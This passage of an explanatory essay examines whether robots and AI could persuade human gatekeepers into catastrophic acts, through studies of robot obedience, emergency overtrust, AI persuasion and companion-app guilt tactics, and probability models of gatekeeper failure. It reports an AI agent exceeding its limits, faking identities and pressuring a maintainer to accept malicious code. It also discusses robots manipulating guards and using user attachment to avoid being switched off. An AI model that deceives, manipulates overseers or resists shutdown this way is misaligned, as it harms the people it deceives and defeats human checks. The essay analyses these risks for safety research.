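However, Hopkin's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* reports on a later study by Saunderson in which robots persuaded people better when the researchers presented them as peers than as authority figures. Both findings can be true, because people can continue a task under supervision without changing their minds.

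#### Following a faulty robot through smoke

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) at the Georgia Institute of Technology raised the apparent stakes by staging a fire. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, controlled by a hidden researcher, led people to a meeting room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. With some people, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When people opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The way they had come in had exit signs over it.

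*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had just watched it perform badly. The study had 42 volunteers in total, including those in variations on the experiment. In some of these variations, an experimenter announced that the robot had broken down. Only obvious mistakes during the emergency itself made people question the robot, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

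The result surprised the researchers, because in their earlier simulations people had stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes. People in real fires also tend to leave by the door they know, so the robot seems to have overcome a strong habit. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. But following the robot in the main experiment was not foolish, because it pointed to a real exit and a building's managers might well know of a reason to avoid the front door.

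The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers considered. The volunteers may have guessed that they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the study. It seems that nobody followed it out of affection. The smoke may have frightened them, but the robot didn't use their fear to win sympathy. It gave them a clear instruction when they had little time to think, and a robot with harmful aims could do the same. The guard might be most likely to make a dangerous mistake during a fire alarm, if a robot marked "Emergency" told him to unlock everything.

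### A robot at a locked door

People who agree to take part in an experiment usually trust the person running it. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, avoided this by testing people who didn't know they were in one. They left a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with no face, beside the locked entrances of two Harvard student residences and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Signs at the doors told residents not to admit strangers, and less than a week earlier the students had been emailed about thieves who got in by following residents. The robot had a camera and could have been carrying anything. In some trials it asked to be let out instead, and in others it carried a box of cookies and displayed the logo of an invented delivery company, Robot Grub.

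The researchers ran 72 trials with 108 people, some alone and some in groups of up to five.

| What the robot asked | Helped by people alone | Helped by groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| To leave the building | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To enter the building | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To enter with cookies | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The robot said "please" if people ignored it, but it told no sad story. With people on their own, the cookies made the biggest difference. Many who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for, while almost everyone who met the Robot Grub version thought it was delivering cookies, and that plausible errand was enough to get it through the door. Groups were more willing than individuals to help even the plain robot, perhaps because each person felt reassured by the others.

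In 15 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of them people helped it anyway. Booth and colleagues found no sign that these people were joking, and suggest that they expected somebody else, such as the security guard, to deal with the danger. The figure may overstate how many people knowingly took the risk, because some may have mentioned a bomb only in the interview after they had opened the door. The difference in helping between this group and everyone else was also not statistically significant by the usual standard. Still, the result shows that being able to name a risk doesn't always stop a person from taking it.

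Much of this behaviour was probably not specific to robots. Booth and colleagues cite an American government report from around 1999 in which undercover agents tried to follow airport staff through restricted doors and succeeded in 71 of 75 attempts. People hold doors open for each other out of habit and politeness, and the students may have extended the habit to a machine. Novelty also played a part. Many students filmed the robot, and one said she had let it in only so that she could post the video on Snapchat.

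This experiment is the closest to the robot electrician's attempt to get past the night guard, though the student who acted most like the guard shouted for security and ran. Unlike residents on their way home, a guard has a duty to question visitors and is trained to do it, and the Harvard study can't show how much difference that makes. It does suggest that the electrician could get in by turning up with a toolbox and a work order, without first spending a year of evenings talking to the guard.

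### Does the robot have to be in the room?

Scheutz's worry about robots in particular assumes that a body makes a machine more persuasive. Experiments can test this by having people interact with the same robot either in person or on a screen. In 2011, Bainbridge and colleagues did this with a humanoid that asked people to help it move books. People greeted it and cooperated with it in both cases. But when the robot was physically there, they were more likely to comply with its request to put books in a rubbish bin, and they gave it more personal space. Booth and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people trust a robot more when it is present.

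Jamy Li's 2015 review of 33 experiments similarly found that robots were generally more persuasive, and people thought better of them, when they were in the room rather than on a screen. People responded to a physical robot shown on a screen much as they did to an animated character. This suggests that sharing a room with the robot matters, and that its having a body somewhere else adds little.

The Manitoba results complicate this slightly, because Geiskkovitch and colleagues found that obedience didn't depend on the robot's body. But they compared one kind of robot with another, whereas Li's review mostly compared presence with absence. Presence may also matter more for a strange request than for a boring one, because it is awkward to refuse somebody who is standing there waiting. If so, part of the advantage comes from ordinary social pressure, which requires no attachment, so it might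 work on the guard the first time he met the robot.

A machine is more persuasive in the room than on a screen, but these experiments don't show that it has to be in the room to persuade anyone. A program on a screen could try to persuade many more people, and it would lose nothing if one of them called the police.

### Hidden operators and low stakes

In the Eindhoven, Duisburg-Essen, Georgia and Harvard experiments, a hidden person controlled the robot, a method roboticists call "Wizard of Oz". This is a sound way to study how people respond to a robot, but it doesn't show that a machine could choose for itself when to beg. A human-level robot could by definition, so this limitation matters less for the susceptibility argument than for a claim about the robots of the time. The operators also had few responses to choose from. At Harvard the robot could repeat its request, answer yes or no,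 give its name as Gaia, or ask people to put it down. When a student in one group asked whether it had a card for the door, it could only ask again to be let in, and the group still let it in.

A robot running a modern language model could invent an answer about the card, remember the student's name and try a different approach the next day. The older experiments may therefore understate what a robot could now achieve. They may also overstate it, because people used to talking machines could find a robot's plea less surprising than students did in 2018. Experiments with scripted robots cannot settle either possibility.

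Researchers have also paid little attention to manipulation in some of the settings where robots are most likely to win people's trust. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviewed research on values and ethics in social robotics in healthcare, education and homes. Of the 43 papers it included, published up to the end of 2023, one was mainly about manipulation and one about attachment. The search would have missed many experiments on persuasion, so the count reflects ethical debate more than laboratory work. Nearly all of the research came from North America and Western Europe. Bartneck's team had already suggested repeating their experiment in Asia, where they thought Buddhist traditions might lead people to distinguish less sharply between living and lifeless things.

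High stakes are the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. No ethics committee would let researchers test whether a robot could talk a guard into releasing a real virus. In the experiments, giving in meant leaving a toy-sized robot switched on, changing a guess or doing more clerical work. A study described by Booth and colleagues suggests that people become more careful as the stakes rise. When a household robot made odd requests, such as throwing away somebody's letters or pouring orange juice into a plant pot, people were less willing to do things they could not undo. But most of the Harvard students who thought of a bomb still opened the door, even though a bomb could have done irreversible harm.

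The experiments were also too short to test the one-way bond that Scheutz described, because ten minutes with a Nao is long enough to feel pity for it but hardly long enough to form a friendship. Over a longer period, the robot's influence might grow, or it might weaken as the owner learned to recognize its tricks. Booth and colleagues think the trust they observed may be fragile, and they doubt that students would be as willing to help after hearing that a robot had been used in a break-in.

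## Whether AI persuasion works through emotion

Most of the robots in these experiments followed short scripts, and each study tested a few hundred people at most. Since late 2024, researchers have run much larger studies of language models, the programs behind chatbots, which compose their own arguments and answer objections as a human-level robot could. Almost all of these studies used typed text, with no body or face. The models changed people's opinions more than most human persuaders did, but seem to have done so mainly by supplying facts, or claims that looked like facts, and much less by appealing to emotion.

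### Political arguments with 77,000 people

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later appeared in *Science*. In it, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom exchanged messages with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from very small ones to the most advanced of spring 2025, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which newer systems have since overtaken. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

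An average version of the AI moved people's views 9.4 points further than those of a control group. The team estimated that combining the best model, instructions and training would move views 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message by the same model. When the team contacted some participants a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

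To find out what made the models persuasive, the team randomly assigned them one of eight strategies. These included storytelling, moral reframing (presenting the position in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (which relies on sympathetic listening). Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction.

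Tailoring messages to each person, which many people fear will make AI persuasive, added less than half a point to their persuasiveness on average when Hackenburg and colleagues tested it. They told the models what participants already thought and why, and in some versions also the participants' age, gender and politics. The number of checkable claims mattered far more, accounting for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions they tested. A robot that had befriended a night guard might therefore gain little in an argument from knowing his children's names, though the friendship itself might help.

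Automated fact-checking, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the claims accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. However, false claims did not seem to be what made the models persuasive, because another model that the team told to make up information persuaded people no better. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

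### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

These results do not show whether a skilled person could have done as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared newer models with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

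| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---:|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then made about 50% more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

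Limiting the AI's speed and length made more difference. Without limits, it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. People said they had learned less from it and found its arguments weaker. Their sense that it understood them fell too, but by only about half as much. If warmth had been the AI's main advantage, the limits should have reduced its persuasiveness less.

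The human persuaders said that in 71 per cent of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

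This result is harder to explain by facts alone. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, but a fact about helping a sick child can also arouse sympathy. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers at both informing them and stirring their emotions. But they also rated it higher on everything else, so their ratings may only reflect that it had convinced them.

### Guilt and neediness in companion apps

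Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, appeal to feelings more openly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the chatbot and then say it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. In some replies the chatbot accused the user of leaving too soon, and in others it implied that it would suffer. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes mental wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies. Because the user was simulated and new to the chatbot, the figures don't show how often real users receive such messages.

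To test whether the tactics work, the team had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot it had built, say goodbye and then leave whenever they liked. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When it said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it said it existed only for them and begged them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds.

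Begging therefore had an effect, but guilt did not explain it. According to people's own ratings, curiosity kept them talking when the chatbot promised one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every type of manipulative reply, but enjoyment explained none of them. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go. One told the needy chatbot, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

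In a separate experiment, people who read the needy message were much more inclined to stop using the app than those who read a neutral one (70 out of 100, compared with 46). The message promising one more thing did not have this effect. So a robot that begged the guard every night might lose his goodwill, but one that told him there was something strange behind the laboratory door might get him to look.

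Curiosity and anger are emotions, so these results support the claim that a machine can influence people through their emotions. They give less support to the idea that it does so through affection or pity. The Duisburg-Essen robot's plea to stay switched on is better evidence for pity. The robot's body may explain the difference, but so may its request, because leaving a chat harms nobody.

### Google DeepMind's trials of manipulation

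In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether manipulation makes an AI more dangerous. They instructed the company's own Gemini 3 Pro to manipulate people and compared the results. The study included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to influence their views on a public policy or their choice between two invented investment funds or two invented food supplements.

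For one group, the model was told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. For a second group, it had the same goal but no such instructions. A third group read one-sided information cards instead. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3 per cent of its replies when it was told to, and in 8.8 per cent when it was not.

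On most measures, the extra manipulation made no detectable difference to what people believed or did. However, the manipulative version was better at strengthening people's existing beliefs about the investments and at reversing their preferences about the supplements. In the policy conversations, appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while disparaging other people or groups was associated with more change in belief.

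Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these last findings for the number of comparisons they made, so some may be due to chance. The model may also have turned to guilt mostly with people who were already resisting it, which would make guilt look less effective than it was. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned people to them at random. It suggests that a model told to manipulate people is little more persuasive than one that only argues for one side.

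### Why calm people are exposed too

The susceptibility argument starts from human emotion, but if facts persuade best, a persuasive robot could be dangerous even if people were not emotional. Suppose the guard distrusts robots and prides himself on deciding by evidence rather than feeling. The robot electrician lies that the laboratory's cooling has failed, and invents a temperature reading, a quotation from the safety manual and an estimate of how soon the virus containers will leak. A guard who decides by evidence would be the most likely to open the door.

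Participants in the contest with the debaters were poor at noticing such falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and people's sense that the persuader had lied. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

This could reflect a lack of opportunity to check more than poor judgement. People in a quick chat about immigration or taxes can't easily check 37 claims, whereas the guard could read the thermometer or telephone the laboratory's manager. A false claim about the world is in this respect easier to defend against than a friendship, because someone else can check it. Checking only works if the guard has time and the robot doesn't control the thermometer.

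The facts may have persuaded people partly by changing how they felt. A list of facts in favour of a policy might make people feel better about it and so judge its risks to be lower, as in Slovic's nuclear power experiment. The studies of AI persuasion can show that factual messages work better than stories or sympathetic listening, but they can't rule out this emotional effect.

### Attachment over several weeks

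Defenders of the susceptibility argument can reply that the conversations in these studies were too short to test it. Scheutz worried about an owner who lives with a robot, and people don't form deep attachments in a nine-minute conversation about taxes. De Freitas and colleagues found that the promise of one more thing worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, but both are very short. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular contact to form.

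In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a longer test in which about 2,000 British adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal workings to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user.

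At first, people found the warm versions much more engaging than the cold ones, but most of this advantage had gone by the twentieth conversation. Their attachment still grew. Each week they reported more sadness at the end of their conversations, and this sadness rose faster with the warm versions. Yet they felt less understood over the weeks. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the way people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

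People became most attached to a moderately warm model, rather than the warmest one. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. The electrician tries to exploit this sadness with its story about being scrapped.

Some people become dependent on chatbots more easily than others. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes another four-week trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or felt more drawn to it, became more emotionally dependent on it. A robot might therefore find it easiest to befriend a guard who already liked it.

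These trials support part of the reply, since they show that attachment can grow over weeks, which studies of single conversations would miss. But being sad to lose a machine is different from breaking a rule for it, as the soldiers who mourned their robots insisted. To test whether attachment leads people to break rules, researchers would have to let people bond with a machine and then have it ask for something they had good reason to refuse. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and that their own study paired strangers. A robot that had befriended the guard might be more persuasive for the same reason, but so might a human colleague who advised him to keep the door shut.

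### What carries over to a robot

A robot could make the same arguments aloud, but it would lose much of the speed that put AI ahead of the debaters. At an ordinary speaking pace, 294 words take about two minutes, and few guards would listen to one such speech after another. The robot could send the guard text messages instead, but then its body would add nothing.

The robot's physical presence might make up for some of this, since people were more willing to go along with robots in the same room than with robots on a screen. The evidence from human persuaders is less encouraging: Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which video persuaded people only slightly better than text, and sympathetic listening made a video conversation no more persuasive. Neither study can show what happens when the persuader is physically present.

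An ordinary adult in the contest moved opinions by 4.7 points, about a third as much as the AI did. A robot with average human abilities would do no better. But real robots are likely to run on language models, so persuasion may be one of the skills at which they far surpass the people they work with.

### Mercier's case that people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much less gullible than these fears imply. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that communication could only have evolved if listeners could protect themselves from liars, since otherwise they would have done better to stop listening. People compare what they hear with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and change their minds mainly in response to good arguments or trustworthy sources. Mercier calls this "open vigilance". He concludes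 that most propaganda and advertising fails, and that when it seems to succeed, the message is usually one people already wanted to hear.

Evidence from elections supports him. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that canvassing, phone calls, letters and advertisements had no effect on whom Americans voted for. Campaigns sometimes changed opinions when they contacted voters months in advance, but the change faded before election day. But in an earlier study, Kalla and Broockman found that a ten-minute doorstep conversation could reduce prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

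The AI experiments seem to contradict this, but they measured opinions straight after the conversations, among people paid for their attention, and usually on issues where party loyalty was weaker than in a general election. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. By then people had gone back to their usual sources and friends, much as voters do between a canvasser's visit and election day.

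Mercier's theory predicts that people respond to arguments, so it can also explain why facts were so persuasive. It less easily explains the finding that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Vigilance depends on clues that a speaker is unreliable, and a model that offers confident details on every subject gives few such clues.

Fading matters less with the guard than in a political campaign, because the robot needs to change his mind only for as long as it takes to open a door. But Mercier's theory also implies that people resist most when a message conflicts with something they firmly believe. A guard presumably believes very firmly that the virus laboratory should stay locked, and few of the participants can have felt as strongly about British policy.

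### From a changed opinion to a dangerous act

Rating an opinion on a scale commits people to nothing, so ratings are a poor guide to what they will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and actions. They had AI models ask people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, using their own names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, conversations with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

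The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects across 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, though with so few versions they could have missed a modest one. But supplying facts about the issue, which was among the best strategies for changing opinions, was the worst of the eight for getting signatures. The best for getting signatures was a combination that let the model choose among the other strategies, including appeals to emotion and to the regret people might feel if they did nothing.

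In these results, emotion mattered more for action than for opinion, but it was not decisive. Every strategy worked, and the best raised signing by only 7.5 percentage points more than the worst. An exploratory analysis suggested that the AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but produced signatures mostly among people who already did. This suggests that it was getting willing people to act. A guard who secretly resented his employer might be willing in this way, but most guards would not be.

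Signing a petition is also easy, legal and unlikely to hurt anyone. A person considering something dangerous has to think about being caught, losing a job or killing somebody. They may also need equipment or another person's help, and any delay gives them a chance to change their mind. Mercier gives the example of a false story from 2016 that a Washington pizzeria was the centre of a child abuse ring. Most of the many people who said they believed it did nothing or left angry reviews of the restaurant, though one man went there with a rifle and fired it.

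We can't tell from an average shift in opinion how many such people there are. A shift of thirteen points could mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people changed their minds completely. If the guard started out certain that the door must stay shut, a small shift wouldn't get him to open it. A patient robot might therefore not ask for the dangerous act at first. Escalating commitment was one of the more successful strategies for the petitions, raising signing by 20.6 percentage points. The electrician could ask the guard to hold a side door, then to lend his pass for a minute, and only later to open the laboratory.

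## From a persuaded person to a catastrophe

If the night guard does open the laboratory, the robot electrician still has to find the right freezer, unlock it and get a container past the cameras. Even then, the stolen virus would not yet have infected anyone, and if a pandemic followed, it would probably leave survivors. The last step of the susceptibility argument is that enough of human safety rests on decisions a robot could sway. Whether that is true depends on how many people have to give in before a catastrophe happens, and on whether the same appeal would work on all of them.

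### Switching off, access, authority and weapons

Four kinds of decision matter most.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Usual checks |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a machine off | Its owner, or the company that runs it | None at home; other managers in a company |
| Granting access | Guards, system administrators, people who approve changes to software | Passes, second reviewers, activity records |
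| Handing over authority | Managers, company boards, ministers | Contracts, regulators, elections |
| Using weapons | Political leaders, officers, crews | Confirmation from several sources, rules requiring two people |

The owner of a household robot can leave it on without asking anyone, but one robot left running is a small danger. When millions of people use the same model, the company that runs it decides whether to switch it off, and its managers have to think about the customers they might lose.

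The checks on weapons are strict but uneven. In the United States, at least two officers have to act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, but the president alone can order the attack. A robot that persuaded one officer would still need the other, and either might refuse, as soldiers sometimes have. A robot that the president trusted would be far more dangerous. But few people get that close to a president, and a robot with ordinary abilities would have to compete with the other advisers.

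Authority is harder to protect because people usually hand it over a little at a time. A power company might let robots schedule repairs one year and approve them the next, without anybody deciding that robots should run the grid.

### How a 5 per cent chance becomes 99 per cent

Imagine that a robot has a 5 per cent chance of swaying any one gatekeeper. The figure is invented, since nobody has measured the real one. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says he persuaded several people to release him in text-chat games where he played an imprisoned AI, but he has never published the transcripts. If each person decides independently and *p* is the chance of swaying one of them, then:

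chance that at least one of *n* people gives in = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

chance that all of *k* people give in = *p*ᵏ

If a robot has a 5 per cent chance of persuading each gatekeeper, independently of the others, and any one of 100 gatekeepers can open the door, its chance of success is about 99 per cent. That chance passes 50 per cent with the 14th person. If three gatekeepers must all agree, the chance is one in 8,000, or about 0.01 per cent.

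| Arrangement | Robot's chance of success |
|---|---:|
| Any one of 100 people can open the door | 99.4% |
| The same, but each person is half as easy to sway | 92% |
| 100 separate doors, each needing two independent people | 22% |
| One door needing three independent people | 0.0125% |
| One door needing three people who all react alike | 5% |

Even training that made every guard twice as hard to sway would lower the first figure only to 92 per cent. Giving each guard an independent colleague who also had to agree would lower it to 22 per cent. The structure of the safeguards therefore matters more than the guards' emotional strength.

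The third and fourth arrangements depend on the colleagues being independent, which is hard to ensure. Three guards who have all befriended the same robot may feel the same pity when it says its owners are about to scrap it. If all three respond to the appeal in the same way, the robot's chance returns to 5 per cent. Partial agreement also greatly raises its chance of success. If the second guard has a 50 per cent chance of giving in once the first has, and the third has an 80 per cent chance once both have, the robot succeeds 2 per cent of the time, 160 times as often as with independent guards. People who decide together may be especially weak checks on each other. At Harvard, groups were much more willing than people on their own to let a plain robot into a locked building.

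A robot that needed to persuade only one of 100 guards would find it harder if the guards reacted similarly. If the first guard's refusal meant that the others would refuse too, trying all 100 would give the robot little more chance of success than trying one.

The 99 per cent figure also assumes that the robot can keep trying. If one in ten of the people who refuse report the attempt, and a single report ends it everywhere, the robot's chance of success falls to about 34 per cent. If half of them report it, the chance falls below 10 per cent. An employer might therefore gain more from making strange requests easy to report than from teaching people to resist them.

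### Charismatic leaders

A few leaders have moved millions of people through emotional appeals, without superhuman intelligence. They had what the sociologist Max Weber called "charismatic authority", which is power that rests on followers' belief in a leader's exceptional qualities instead of on law or custom.

Adolf Hitler joined a tiny party in Munich in 1919. It won less than 3 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 37 per cent in July 1932, after the Depression had put millions of Germans out of work. Even then, he became chancellor only because President Hindenburg appointed him, with the support of conservative politicians who expected to control him. He then had a civil service, a police force and an army to carry out his orders. His speeches helped him gain power, but that took more than a decade, and they drew on existing anger about the war and unemployment.

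Shoko Asahara, the founder of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, is closer to the case of the virus laboratory. He attracted thousands of followers from the 1980s, including trained chemists and biologists, and persuaded some of them to make weapons for a coming apocalypse. The sect's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 13 people. Its attempts to use biological weapons seem to have killed nobody. Asahara's case shows that one person can persuade educated people to attempt mass murder, but that even devoted followers may be unable to carry it out.

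Most people who try to lead a mass movement fail and are forgotten, so the famous cases make charisma look more reliable than it is. A robot of average ability would probably fail too, but its copies could make thousands of attempts and would need only a few to succeed. They would also have to keep the failed attempts from alerting everyone else.

### The maintainer who refused

In a recent incident, an AI system tried to sway a real gatekeeper. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of these runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

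In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project. Anyone can propose changes to such a project, but a maintainer decides which to accept. The agent created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve its code, but the maintainer refused.

A student had warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the student did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent. When a second account defended the first, he began to doubt his own judgement. He then ran the code on an isolated system and confirmed that it was malicious.

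The second account seemed to offer an independent opinion, but the same agent controlled both accounts. Fake accounts are an easy way to defeat a rule that several people must agree, if nobody checks who those people are. Karnofsky imagined AI systems recruiting human allies, but this agent invented its allies. The student's test of the code was a better safeguard than another opinion, because no number of fake supporters could change the result.

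AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases the agent had come close to succeeding and human vigilance had made the difference. The incident can't show how often such attempts would occur or succeed. AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse and given the agents open access to the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to exceed its limits to solve the task. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Still, nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it did so to finish its task.

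The agent relied on false claims and social pressure, and did not try to befriend anyone. It had no body, and it was probably much better at programming than an average adult. But creating a fake supporter takes no unusual ability, and people have done it for as long as they have argued online.

### GPT-4o and the off switch

The clearest evidence so far of users' feelings affecting a decision to switch off an AI system comes from OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default model in ChatGPT for more than a year. The programmer Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that there was no transition period.

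Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". On 8 August Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again. He also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it. In Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman calls the sudden removal a mistake and says people's attachment to particular models is different from, and stronger than, their attachment to earlier technology.

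The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to change how they worked and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of newer models, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Campaigners objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users couldn't choose the old model, but OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms the date and adds that software developers could still use the model.

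Affection was only one reason for the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work. These posts came from only 381 accounts and were all in English, so they are a poor guide to how most users felt. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found that people also questioned whether the replacement was good enough and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable.

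*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how safely GPT models respond to vulnerable users, mentions one researcher's warning that attachment to an emotionally attuned model is itself a safety concern, because it can lead people to oppose the model's retirement. GPT-4o's first removal partly supports this. OpenAI had recently admitted that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, yet it restored the model within days when users protested. However, the protest threatened OpenAI's income, and nobody thought that GPT-4o might kill millions of people. A company that believed its model could do so would have a much stronger reason to ignore its customers.

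Many people became attached to GPT-4o and wanted to keep it, but none of them had the power to decide. They could only make it harder for OpenAI to retire the model. Some of the staff did not share the attachment, and Wu quotes an OpenAI employee who publicly hoped that the model would die soon. ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign, counts 23,930 signatures on its main petition and describes about thirty people holding a vigil outside OpenAI's offices after the retirement. The campaign's only victory so far is the model's return in August 2025. A robot that wanted to avoid being switched off would do better to win over the few people who make that decision, unless its other supporters could drive those people out of business.

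### Why institutions might absorb such attempts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society has many ways to resist a dangerous AI system. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people and organisations stayed in control. They expect AI's effects to arrive slowly too, because people have to build products from new methods, try them out and reorganise their work around them.

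They argue that this is especially true where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier research they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a person will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Institutions have reason to be cautious. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

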